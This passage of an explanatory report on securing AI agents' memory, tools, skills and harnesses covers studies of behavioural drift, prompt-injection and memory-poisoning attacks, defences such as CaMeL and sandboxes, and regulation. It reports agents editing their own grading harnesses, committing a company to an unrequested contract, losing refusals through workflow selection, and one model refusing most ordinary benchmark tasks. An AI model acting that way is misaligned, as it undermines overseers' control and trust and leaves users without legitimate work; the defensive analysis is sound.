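The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the test shows that models will follow a misleading history but not how often agents acquire one. They also let a customer service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated rounds. The agent's behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse, shortly after the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The researchers used only ten test questions at each checkpoint, so the timing of the decline is more informative than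 the exact rates.

### Tools and hidden flaws

A tool that an agent writes for one task can carry a flaw into the next. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. In each pair, the agent could write and save a tool during a harmless first task, then was given a sensitive second one. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, ranging from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. The saved tool was flawed in about half of these failures. In the rest, the agent used a sound tool unsafely, usually by leaving out a check.

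For example, one agent wrote a tool for removing personal details from customer records, based on a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. When the agent later used the tool on medical records, it left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient. The rates don't show how much reusing tools added to the danger, because an agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might have made the same mistake.

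Even tools that agents write for safety can have flaws. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, had agents write programs to detect dangerous actions. With GPT-4o and DeepSeek, an average of more than 20% of the new programs had security vulnerabilities. A separate auditing agent that checked programs before reuse cut the share of vulnerable programs from 44.8% to 8.2% for DeepSeek's programming tasks.

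Shao and colleagues also offered agents public code in which they had hidden malicious parts, and even the best model refused only 7.3% of it. This resembles the attacks on tool and skill suppliers more than it resembles drift, because somebody planted the malicious parts.

### Workflows and the most detailed answer

AFlow is a program that searches for a better workflow, or sequence of steps, by trying variations and using their scores to decide what to try next. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds on ordinary programming problems, with Qwen2.5-72B as the model. The search started with a single step that wrote an answer. The winning workflow wrote three answers independently and then chose among them.

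With this process, refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step could favor a more detailed answer even when it was more dangerous.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the choosing step prefers any answer to a refusal. The workflow then refuses only if all three attempts do:

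0.363³ ≈ 0.048

The predicted refusal rate of 4.8% is close to the measured 5.6%. The match is partly luck, because attempts at the same request are not fully independent. But the match shows that a workflow can remove most of a model's refusals without making any single attempt less likely to refuse.

### How much the fixes recovered

Shao and colleagues tested short instructions as fixes for memory and workflows. For memory, they told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. For workflows, they told the step that makes the choice to pay attention to safety. The last column is calculated from their results.

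| Test | Before | After | With the fix | Share of the change reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory: successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% | 38% |
| Memory: unsafe answers after a misleading history | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
| Workflow: successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% | 20% |

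For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers proposed scanning each new tool and checking it again before reuse, but did not test this.

They also studied models that retrain their own weights, which is outside the definition of drift used here. All the models they trained on self-generated data became less safe. A computer-use agent that planned its own training lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. A hash of the weights would at least reveal that these models had changed, but it would not detect the changes behind any of the results in the table.

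### The 2026 replication

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the memory test on 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The result held for these models, but this was not an independent check because several of the researchers had worked on the original study. The table gives the share of unsafe answers without and with the misleading history.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
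|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% → 90% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 20% |
| Grok 4 | 40% → 70% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 70% | 10% → 60% |
| Qwen3-max | 50% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 60% | 0% → 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% → 80% | 0% → 90% | 0% → 60% | 0% → 40% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 70% → 90% | 10% → 100% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 40% |
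| GLM-4.7 | 80% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 40% |
| Kimi K2 | 60% → 80% | 0% → 90% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 40% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 50% → 80% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 50% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 50% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 70% | 0% → 30% |
| Average | 48% → 81% | 1% → 89% | 0% → 64% | 1% → 32% |

Customer service gives the clearest result. In sales, the models were already unsafe about half the time without any memory. The test had only 40 cases in total, so a single case can change a figure by 10 points. Adding a warning to the prompt lowered the average only to 80% in service and 54% in sales, and two models did worse in sales with the warning.

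Liu and colleagues also repeated the test of self-written tools and found unsafe rates between 24% and 56%. They report a rate of zero before the agents began saving tools, but this baseline means little because they counted only failures in which an agent reused a saved tool.

Their last experiment is evidence against a general decline. For 48 hours, agents running on OpenClaw used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite the file that held their core instructions. The researchers gave one rewritten file to four models and tried 30 prompt injections on each. The attacks succeeded less often on all four, though by only one attack on two of them. Many popular Moltbook posts were about security, so what the agents read may have made them safer.

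### Harmless experience

Agents can drift even without misleading histories. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect experience only from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. Unsafe behavior increased in all 21 comparisons, across seven models and three safety tests. On one web test, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stayed at zero in the replication.

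To test whether the longer context was the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38%, close to the original 37%, so the likely cause is the content of the experience. Records of completed tasks show the model how to act but almost never when to stop. Retrieving more of them made the agents less safe, even though each record was harmless. Adding examples of refusals reduced the problem but also made the agents refuse more legitimate requests.

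Biased feedback can make an agent's behavior less safe. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, gave nine models memories that already contained misleading entries, so their test combines tampering with drift. Simulated users then praised risky shortcuts and criticized caution. By the third round of questions, 86% of answers were unsafe, compared with 75% for agents that received no such feedback. Adding a memory-correction tool and web search reduced the share of unsafe answers from 86% to 50%.

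### Harnesses that revise themselves

Some agents now edit the harness code as well. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a fixed model examines records of its own runs, proposes small changes to its harness and keeps only those that don't lower its benchmark results. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, state the goal of such systems as choosing a harness h to

maximize E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ B and G(h, h₀) = 1

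E is the average over tasks. R is 1 if an outside checker accepts the agent's work and 0 otherwise, C is the number of tokens used, and B is a limit on C. G is a gate that equals 1 if the new code runs and the harness does no worse than the starting harness h₀ on tasks kept out of the search.

In a test on software repairs with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the starting harness solved 2 of 40 problems. An optimizer that could rewrite the whole harness, without a gate to check its changes, raised this to 17 but nearly quadrupled the token use. Changing one module at a time, with a gate to check each change, raised it to 16 and used less than half the original tokens. The gate rejected a change that allowed more steps, because it improved results on the development problems but worsened them on the validation set.

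This kind of gate can prevent declines only in what it measures. The formula does not cover refusing harmful requests or asking before making a payment unless R or G tests for them. SE-Agent's strategies came from ordinary repair work, and a gate that counted repairs would not have detected the agent's falling refusal rate.

An agent may also improve its score by changing how the harness measures it. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used an AI auditor to look for such edits and other integrity breaches in the published runs of five systems. The auditor flagged 18% to 85% of the rounds of changes, depending on the system. These rates are rough, because in tests with planted edits the auditor missed a quarter of the bad ones and flagged 6% of the harmless ones. In the two systems with the longest runs, some early edits remained in the final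 best agent. The paper calls this "harness tampering", although the agents had permission to edit the code.

Shah and Kathrotia conclude that a harness that can change should never control its own permissions, grading or logs. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) likewise recommends keeping safeguards outside the harness, because an agent might remove restrictions written into it. The furniture maker's €2,500 limit is in the harness settings, so it would be safer in a payment service that the assistant can't edit.

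### Permission to write and permission to influence

Asking whether a change was unauthorized is a good way to look for tampering, as long as you trace the change back to whoever caused it. The forger had no permission to supply the false account number, even though the assistant had permission to save it. The question is usually too narrow to detect drift, which authorized changes can cause. The furniture maker's assistant, for example, saved notes with the company's permission.

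In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish permission to store something from "activation authority", the right to influence a later decision. The firm let the assistant record that the bookkeeper disliked being asked, but never agreed that this record could replace the comparison of account numbers. Chen and colleagues also point out that a change's success shows it is useful but does not authorize its wider use.

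More detailed permissions would help where the owner has written down what must not change. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) includes a case in which a change made with valid credentials weakens a core rule that policy forbids anyone to amend. The change passes the check on authority and fails only the check on the rule. But the agents tested by Zhao and colleagues changed no written rule. They became more likely to act, and no permission system would have recorded that as an event.

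People want agents to learn, so a change in behavior is not always a fault. It is more useful to test whether the agent still does the things its owner depends on, such as asking about a changed account number.

### Why integrity checks pass

Suppose the furniture maker checks everything it can. The hashes of the weights, the harness and the system prompt all match. The memory store changes daily, so the firm accepts a new hash after each permitted write, and the log correctly names the assistant as the writer. All the checks pass, even though the assistant has stopped asking about new account numbers.

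*MutMem* (2026), a design for agent memory, distinguishes between keeping old records, authorizing changes, detecting unauthorized changes and establishing that a record is true. Cryptography can support the first three but not the fourth. Drift can occur even when all four are achieved, because a true record, such as a note that a bookkeeper dislikes being asked questions, can still change how the agent behaves.

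*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) suggests combining records that reveal alterations with regular checks of the stored entries. The combination could catch the assistant's note, which is plainly a bad rule. It would be less effective against the drift that Zhao and colleagues found, in which each entry was harmless on its own.

### Comparing the agent with an earlier copy

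To detect drift, someone has to compare the agent's behavior with its behavior when the firm approved it. For a harmful action A, the drift by time t is

D_t = Pr(A | θ, S_t) − Pr(A | θ, S_0)

where S_0 is the approved setup and S_t is the current one. This is the formula for the reach of an edit, with months of small permitted edits in place of a single one. A useful comparison has several requirements:

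- The firm needs a complete working copy of S_0, including its memory, tools, skills, prompts and harness. A hash can identify that setup but can't recreate it.
- The test tasks must include some where the right action is to refuse, ask or stop. Ordinary invoices would show no difference between the two versions of the assistant.
- The tests should run on disposable copies, because an agent that saves its test tasks changes the memory being tested.
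- Both versions must use the same weights. If a provider has replaced the model since the approval, the comparison also measures that change.
- Each version needs enough runs. Reliably detecting a rise from 17% to 23%, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, would take about 700 independent runs of each version to succeed four times out of five.

Finding the cause of a change in an agent's behavior takes further comparisons. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a pilot test that changed an agent's prompt, let the agent accumulate memory and then restored the old prompt, to measure how much of the change in its answers remained. The test never restored the prompt and cleared the memory together, so it could not show whether the remaining change was a lasting effect of the edit or an effect of the extra text in the agent's context.

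## Technical protections for the parts outside the weights

Comparing an agent with an earlier copy can reveal that its behavior has changed, but it doesn't block a wrong payment. In its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, divides the protections that might block such a payment into two kinds. Deterministic controls apply a fixed rule whatever the model outputs, while probabilistic controls only make an attack less likely to succeed. A deployer can also limit who can change the parts outside the weights and keep a way to reverse bad changes.

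### Limits enforced outside the model

A **sandbox** is an isolated environment that gives an agent access only to chosen files and programs. Network limits restrict which outside addresses the agent can contact. If a malicious skill tries to upload stolen passwords, the sandbox can keep the passwords out of reach and network limits can block the upload. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that a harness doesn't provide this isolation by itself.

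A sandbox does not stop an agent from misusing functions it is allowed to use. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) note that if the sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible email. The sandbox also permits the office assistant's connection to the bank, so a payment to the forger would go through.

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, a new task produces a token that records who requested it and what it covers. The harness exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each valid for one resource and action. The credentials stay out of the context window, and the affected system checks each request again.

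The furniture maker's bank key, which can pay only registered suppliers, could also expire after an hour and be limited to payments of €2,500 or less. That limit would still apply if someone removed the check from the harness. The drawback is that someone has to register the new account whenever a supplier really changes banks.

Limits on recipients and amounts can still permit an action nobody wanted. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount are acceptable, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. OpenAI therefore recommends separate approval for new commitments. It also notes that stopping an agent doesn't cancel credentials it has already received, so a company responding to an incident has to stop the agent and cancel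 its credentials.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted prompt injections, to measure how enforcing limits in the infrastructure affects task completion. The limits lowered the agents' completion rate by 8.6 percentage points.

### The three-property rule

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders in one agent. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent send the private data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule: an agent may have at most two of the three properties in one session, unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place.

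Meta also widened two of the properties, extending "private data" to include sensitive systems and "outside communication" to include any change the agent makes to the world. The wider version suits the furniture maker, because the forger wants money and doesn't need to steal data.

The office assistant has all three properties. It reads mail from strangers, has access to supplier notes and the bank, and can make payments. The firm could remove any one of them:

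| Property removed | How the assistant would work | Functions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It reads mail only from approved senders | Handling inquiries from new customers and invoices from new suppliers |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It reads and answers mail without access to the notes, old mail or the bank | Matching invoices with suppliers, checking account numbers and paying |
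| Outside communication and changes | It reads mail and notes, and prepares payments and replies as drafts | Paying, replying and saving notes without the bookkeeper's approval |

The last option preserves the most useful work, because the assistant can still find the invoice, compare the account numbers and fill in the payment form. A list of approved senders is weaker protection than it seems, because a forger may break into a real supplier's mailbox.

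The rule has a gap involving memory, because Meta applies it to each session and lets a new session start with a different pair of properties. Suppose the assistant reads a stranger's mail on Monday, when it can't pay, and saves the false account number. On Tuesday it can pay but reads no outside mail, and it uses the saved number. To close the gap, the firm has to count saving a note as a change and treat any note based on outside mail as untrusted. Meta says following the rule isn't enough, since a user may approve a warning without reading it.

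### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, lets an agent keep all three properties by controlling how they interact. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it converts the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything untrusted. For example, if the bookkeeper types, "Pay today's invoice from Brandt Timber if the account matches our notes," CaMeL turns that request into a program before the agent reads the invoice.

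1. A "privileged" model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but not the mail. It writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python:

```
message = get_mail(sender="Brandt Timber")
invoice = extract(message, ["account", "amount"])
note = search_notes("Brandt Timber")
if invoice.account == note.account:
    pay(account=note.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
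3. For the second line, the interpreter gives the email to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. This model returns an account number and an amount in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels, so it marks the amount as coming from outside mail.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule that the deployer has written. The rule for payments might require an account number from the supplier notes and an amount under €2,500. If the call breaks the rule, the interpreter refuses it or asks the user.

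A hidden instruction in the email can't make this program change the supplier's record, because the program has no step that saves a note. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return a false amount, which is why CaMeL needs the labels and rules. Willison's earlier design had the two models but no labels, and an attacker could have used it to redirect a document to another address.

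CaMeL would not help if the account number in the notes were already false. The payment would still satisfy the rule because its account number came from the notes and matched them.

The rules also apply to one call at a time, which makes it hard to require that one step come before another. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole program before any tool runs. Their software works out every path the program could take and tests each one against rules such as

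A[¬pay U compare]

Here A means "on every path", ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the rule forbids payment until the program has compared the account numbers. The rule would catch a plan that skipped the comparison because someone had deleted that line from the invoice skill. The checker then gives the faulty path to the privileged model so that the model can write a better plan.

### CaMeL's security and its cost in completed tasks

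CaMeL blocks nearly all the attacks in published tests, but agents using it complete fewer tasks. The table shows results without and with CaMeL on AgentDojo or versions of it. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 openly released models, most of them small. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which a main agent delegates work to other agents.

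| Test | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, average of 15 models | 16.7% → 0.14% | 59.4% → 24.9% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% | 78.4% → 38.1% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 86.6% → 73.2% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0% | 91.1% → 84.4% |

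The completion figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 of the 97 tasks. It refused the other 52, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these attacks are too weak to show how much protection CaMeL adds to the best models.

According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL's developers originally reported that it completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) described its task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. The newer results support this description only for the strongest models, which still lost 7 to 13 points.

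CaMeL may also complete fewer tasks than the last four rows suggest, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without any rules on data (the checks in step 5). In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with each of two models when such rules were on. Allowing approved exceptions in that paper's own agent recovered some of the lost tasks but weakened security. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attempted attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system.

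Most failures in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its program. The bookkeeper's usual request, "Please deal with the new mail", would suit a CaMeL agent poorly, because the privileged model would have to plan for invoices, complaints and delivery questions without knowing which had arrived.

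Smaller models often fail earlier. In 68% of attempts in the tests by Xu and colleagues, one model failed to produce a program that would run. CaMeL also used an average of 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an unprotected agent. Operating a computer screen takes even more tokens, because the plan has to allow for everything the agent might encounter. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000 on 17 such tasks.

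Xu and colleagues' own design, CapLite, doesn't let the model write anything that decides what is allowed. Ordinary code derives the rules from the tool schemas, and money can go only to an account the user has stated or confirmed. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded. CapLite completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as CaMeL, and used 17,100 tokens per task. The office assistant would have to ask the user about every payment, because the instruction "Please deal with the new mail" contains no account number.

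CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, every attack that still succeeded began when one agent put outside text into its instructions to another, which treated the text as its user's request. Sending such text through a separate data channel stopped these attacks, but lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate further, to 66.0%. Peters-Gill and colleagues also cite a flaw that *The LLMbda Calculus* describes, in which CaMeL's interpreter can label a value as trusted even though untrusted data influenced it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore goes too far when it says that CaMeL "always knows exactly where each piece of data originated".

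### Signed versions, pinned versions and review

A **digital signature** lets anyone verify that the holder of a particular secret key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. **Pinning** means recording the exact version a deployer has tested and refusing to load any other. Signatures protect against impostors and changes made in transit, but not against a publisher who turns hostile. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious version, but a firm that had pinned an earlier version would have kept running the earlier one.

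Neither measure covers material outside the package, such as the web page in AIR's test or code on somebody else's server. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to test updates and approve them promptly.

OpenAI advises treating a new action or a changed input schema as a new capability and blocking it until its owner has reviewed it. It also recommends letting a coding agent propose a change but not merge it into the main code. Keeping these two permissions separate can also protect a harness and its system prompt. Someone got around xAI's review to change Grok's prompt, so it is safer for the software to block any edit that a second person hasn't approved. Review can still miss mistakes, as it did with the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning.

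An inventory lists every component in use, with its version, owner and permissions. OpenAI recommends an "agent bill of materials" to document the software behind an agent. The list lets a firm find out quickly whether it uses a package that has become malicious. It doesn't prevent anything by itself, but a gateway can enforce it by blocking tools that aren't on it. OpenAI also advises testing components in combination, because a tool that reads private data is more dangerous alongside one that sends messages.

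### Provenance, expiry and rollback for memory

Pinning doesn't suit a memory store, which has to change during normal work. The harness can label each entry with its **provenance**, which records where the information came from, when the agent saved it and who approved it. The furniture maker could then require the bookkeeper's approval for any account number that came from an email. The harness should assign the label itself, because a hostile email might cause the model to write a false one. The label also has to stay attached when the agent summarizes its notes. *PerMIT* (2026) argues that entries need protection for as long as they exist, because defenses that check one turn at a time are not enough.

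Provenance does not show whether an entry is still valid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement. In one case, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one did not. No system reliably enforced the change. Some never recorded that the old policy had been revoked, and others recorded the revocation but still retrieved the old policy. Two systems returned both versions and ranked the old one higher, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

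A signature or provenance check would have accepted the old policy because the organization had written it. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks entries as the agent retrieves them. It withholds an entry if the memory system exposes a label marking the entry as revoked, or if the entry conflicts with its replacement.

An expiry date works in a similar way. If supplier notes expire after four weeks unless the bookkeeper renews them, a false account number has less time to cause wrong payments. But the harness has to check the date at retrieval, and the bookkeeper has to check each number before renewing it.

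Rollback restores an earlier version of the memory store. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed offered any way to do this. For rollback to be useful, the firm needs both a saved copy and a record of which actions relied on the bad entry. Without that record, the furniture maker could restore Brandt Timber's real account number but wouldn't know which payments to try to recover.

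### What attestation proves

**Attestation** lets a computer prove which software it has loaded. A protected part of the processor calculates a hash of the software and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. The signed message includes a fresh random number from whoever is checking, so an attacker can't reuse an old message. The checker compares the hash with that of an approved version.

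Attestation could partly solve the problem of remote tools. If the bank's server supported it, the furniture maker, which now has only the provider's word, could confirm at each connection that the server had loaded the reviewed version.

But attestation proves only which version of the software is running. As with a hash of the weights, a faulty version passes if someone has approved it. Attestation also covers only what the hash includes, normally the code and settings loaded at startup. Incoming mail and new notes arrive later, so attestation would not reveal any drift they cause in the agent's behavior.

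OpenAI draws a related distinction: "Authentication establishes what is executing; authorization determines what it may do". Attestation is most useful when authentication and authorization work together. For example, the bank could issue a payment credential only to an approved version of the harness and still limit what that credential can pay for.

### Training, classifiers and human approval

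Developers train models to give a stranger's text less authority than the user's request. This helps, but no model resists every attack. *Bounded Agents* cites a public contest in which people made 272,000 attempts at prompt injection on 13 leading models. All 13 complied at least sometimes, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. If a forger had a 0.5% chance with each email and the attempts were independent, 200 emails would succeed at least once with a probability of

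1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Classifiers check the model's input, output or internal activity for signs of an attack. They have the same weakness against repeated attempts, and they miss false facts much more often than hostile commands. Willison argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. That is a good reason not to rely on a classifier alone, but one that catches most attacks still reduces how often the other protections have to stop one.

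Human approval can stop an action that the software does not flag, but only if the person has the right information. A request that says "Pay €1,840 to an account Brandt Timber has not used before" gives the bookkeeper a reason to telephone, while "Approve bank payment?" is almost useless. OpenAI recommends showing the action's effect, the affected resource and the destination. To keep requests few enough for people to read, Tallam and Miller suggest letting agents read ordinary data freely, asking for light confirmation of minor changes, and requiring strong approval for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

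### What leading developers recommend and call unsolved

The Frontier Model Forum recommends several layers of protection because it doesn't consider detection alone reliable while research on prompt injection is still maturing. Its recommendations include sandboxes, minimal access, directories of vetted tools, logs, and confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. For riskier uses, it suggests the three-property rule.

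The brief also covers what doesn't work yet. Granting a permission for one task and revoking it afterward is promising, but awkward for an agent that does the same job every day. Common login standards are designed for software that behaves predictably. Developers lack standard tests for many attacks, and for reliability when nobody is attacking. Monitoring long tasks without invading users' privacy is another open problem. Approval requests may create only an illusion of oversight, especially when many agents work in parallel.

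Its advice on memory is less detailed. It describes memory poisoning but makes no specific recommendations about expiry, provenance for stored entries or rollback. Ding and colleagues found few rollback systems, which suggests that researchers have neglected this area too.

### Which protections work against which changes

The table applies these protections to six attacks on the office assistant:

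- **Harness:** someone removes the €2,500 check.
- **Prompt:** someone deletes the rule about paying only known suppliers.
- **Memory:** Brandt Timber's account number in the notes is already false.
- **Tool:** an update to a locally installed mail tool uploads mail to a stranger's website.
- **Skill:** an update removes the line about comparing account numbers.
- **Email:** a hidden instruction tells the assistant to change a supplier's account number.

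The entries are judgments based on how each protection works. They assume the attacker can't sign or approve changes and that the bank enforces its own limits. The entry "Limits" means the protection reduces the damage after the attack has begun.

| Protection | Harness | Prompt | Memory | Tool | Skill | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and network limits | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Limits | Nothing | Nothing |
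| Bank credential for registered accounts, up to €2,500 | Limits | Limits | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Limits |
| Three-property rule, with a person approving payments and notes | Limits | Limits | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Limits |
| CaMeL with payment rules | Nothing | Limits | Nothing | Nothing | Limits | Prevents |
| Signed and pinned versions | Prevents | Prevents | Nothing | Prevents | Prevents | Nothing |
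| Review of every edit and update | Detects | Detects | Nothing | Detects | Detects | Nothing |
| Provenance on notes | Nothing | Nothing | Detects | Nothing | Nothing | Limits |
| Expiry of notes | Nothing | Nothing | Limits | Nothing | Nothing | Limits |
| Rollback | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Inventory with hashes | Detects | Detects | Nothing | Detects | Detects | Nothing |
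| Attestation that covers all installed files | Detects | Detects | Nothing | Detects | Detects | Nothing |
| Training and classifiers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Often prevents |

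## What current laws, standards and company policies cover

The furniture maker is free to decide whether to pin its skills, restrict its bank credential or record where its notes came from. Most rules written specifically for advanced AI put their duties on the company that trained the model, so they affect the office assistant only indirectly. Five questions show how much of an agent a rule covers:

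1. Does it apply to the weights, the whole model or the deployed system?
2. Which asset must somebody secure?
3. Which changes require a new assessment?
4. Who is responsible?
5. Must anyone report tampering with memory, tools, skills or harness code?

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a group meant for the most advanced models on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must secure both the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model".

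The EU AI Act's cybersecurity duty covers the model, which includes more than the weights but less than an agent, because the Act distinguishes a model from an AI system built on it. Under *Recital 114*, the duty applies whether a company offers the model alone or inside a system or product, so a provider can't escape it by building the model into an agent. Even then, the duty concerns the model rather than the whole agent.

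A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission, gives companies one way to comply with the Act. Its security chapter is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the Act's rules on systemic risk.

Companies that sign the code promise adequate cybersecurity for "their models and their physical infrastructure along the entire model lifecycle" against unauthorized release, unauthorized access and theft. Most of the detailed measures concern weights the company has not published. The company keeps a register of every device that stores these weights, encrypts the weights, and checks at least every six months who can access them. Other measures include filtering suspicious email, updating software, isolating models in sandboxes and checking training data for tampering.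 None of the measures specifically protects an agent's memory store, tool registry or skills.

The code also exempts a model from these security measures if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little from the weaker model, but not for tampering, because an assistant built on that model can still be made to pay a forged invoice.

The code's rules on assessing risk cover much more. They apply to providers of models "and not AI systems", but providers should consider the software that others may reasonably be expected to build the model into. Tests should use scaffolding and tools like those the model will have in practice. The report a provider sends to the Commission's AI Office must include the system prompt. Providers must also describe, as far as they know, how the model fits into AI systems.

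A provider must update that report if it has reason to believe something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The code's examples include "access to additional tools" and changes in how AI systems use the model. If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

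These triggers cover outer layers, but only when a change affects systemic risk. The code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of many people or of important decision-makers. Giving a model a new tool for attacking computer networks would probably require a reassessment. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 probably would not have required one, because the reported harm was lower-quality work. If the furniture maker adds a payment tool, the model's provider may never find out.

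The code requires reports of serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the harm:

| Harm to which the model's involvement led | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

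The deadlines start when the provider learns that its model was involved, even indirectly. In a later report, the provider has to analyze the cause, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed. If a poisoned memory entry led an agent to break into a hospital's network, the entry would belong in that report as part of the cause. If someone found the entry before it did any harm, the provider would not have to report the tampering.

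The AI Act also has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and the organizations that operate them (Article 1, AGORA's copy). These rules cover the deployed system. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, which could include memory poisoning. But a system is classed as high-risk by its purpose, such as sorting job applications, so an assistant that pays invoices would not normally qualify. The high-risk rules also take effect on their own timetable.

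### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's copy of the law, these developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". This duty covers tampering as well as theft, so it would apply if an insider replaced a model's weights with an altered set. It does not mention the harness, system prompt, memory, tools or skills.

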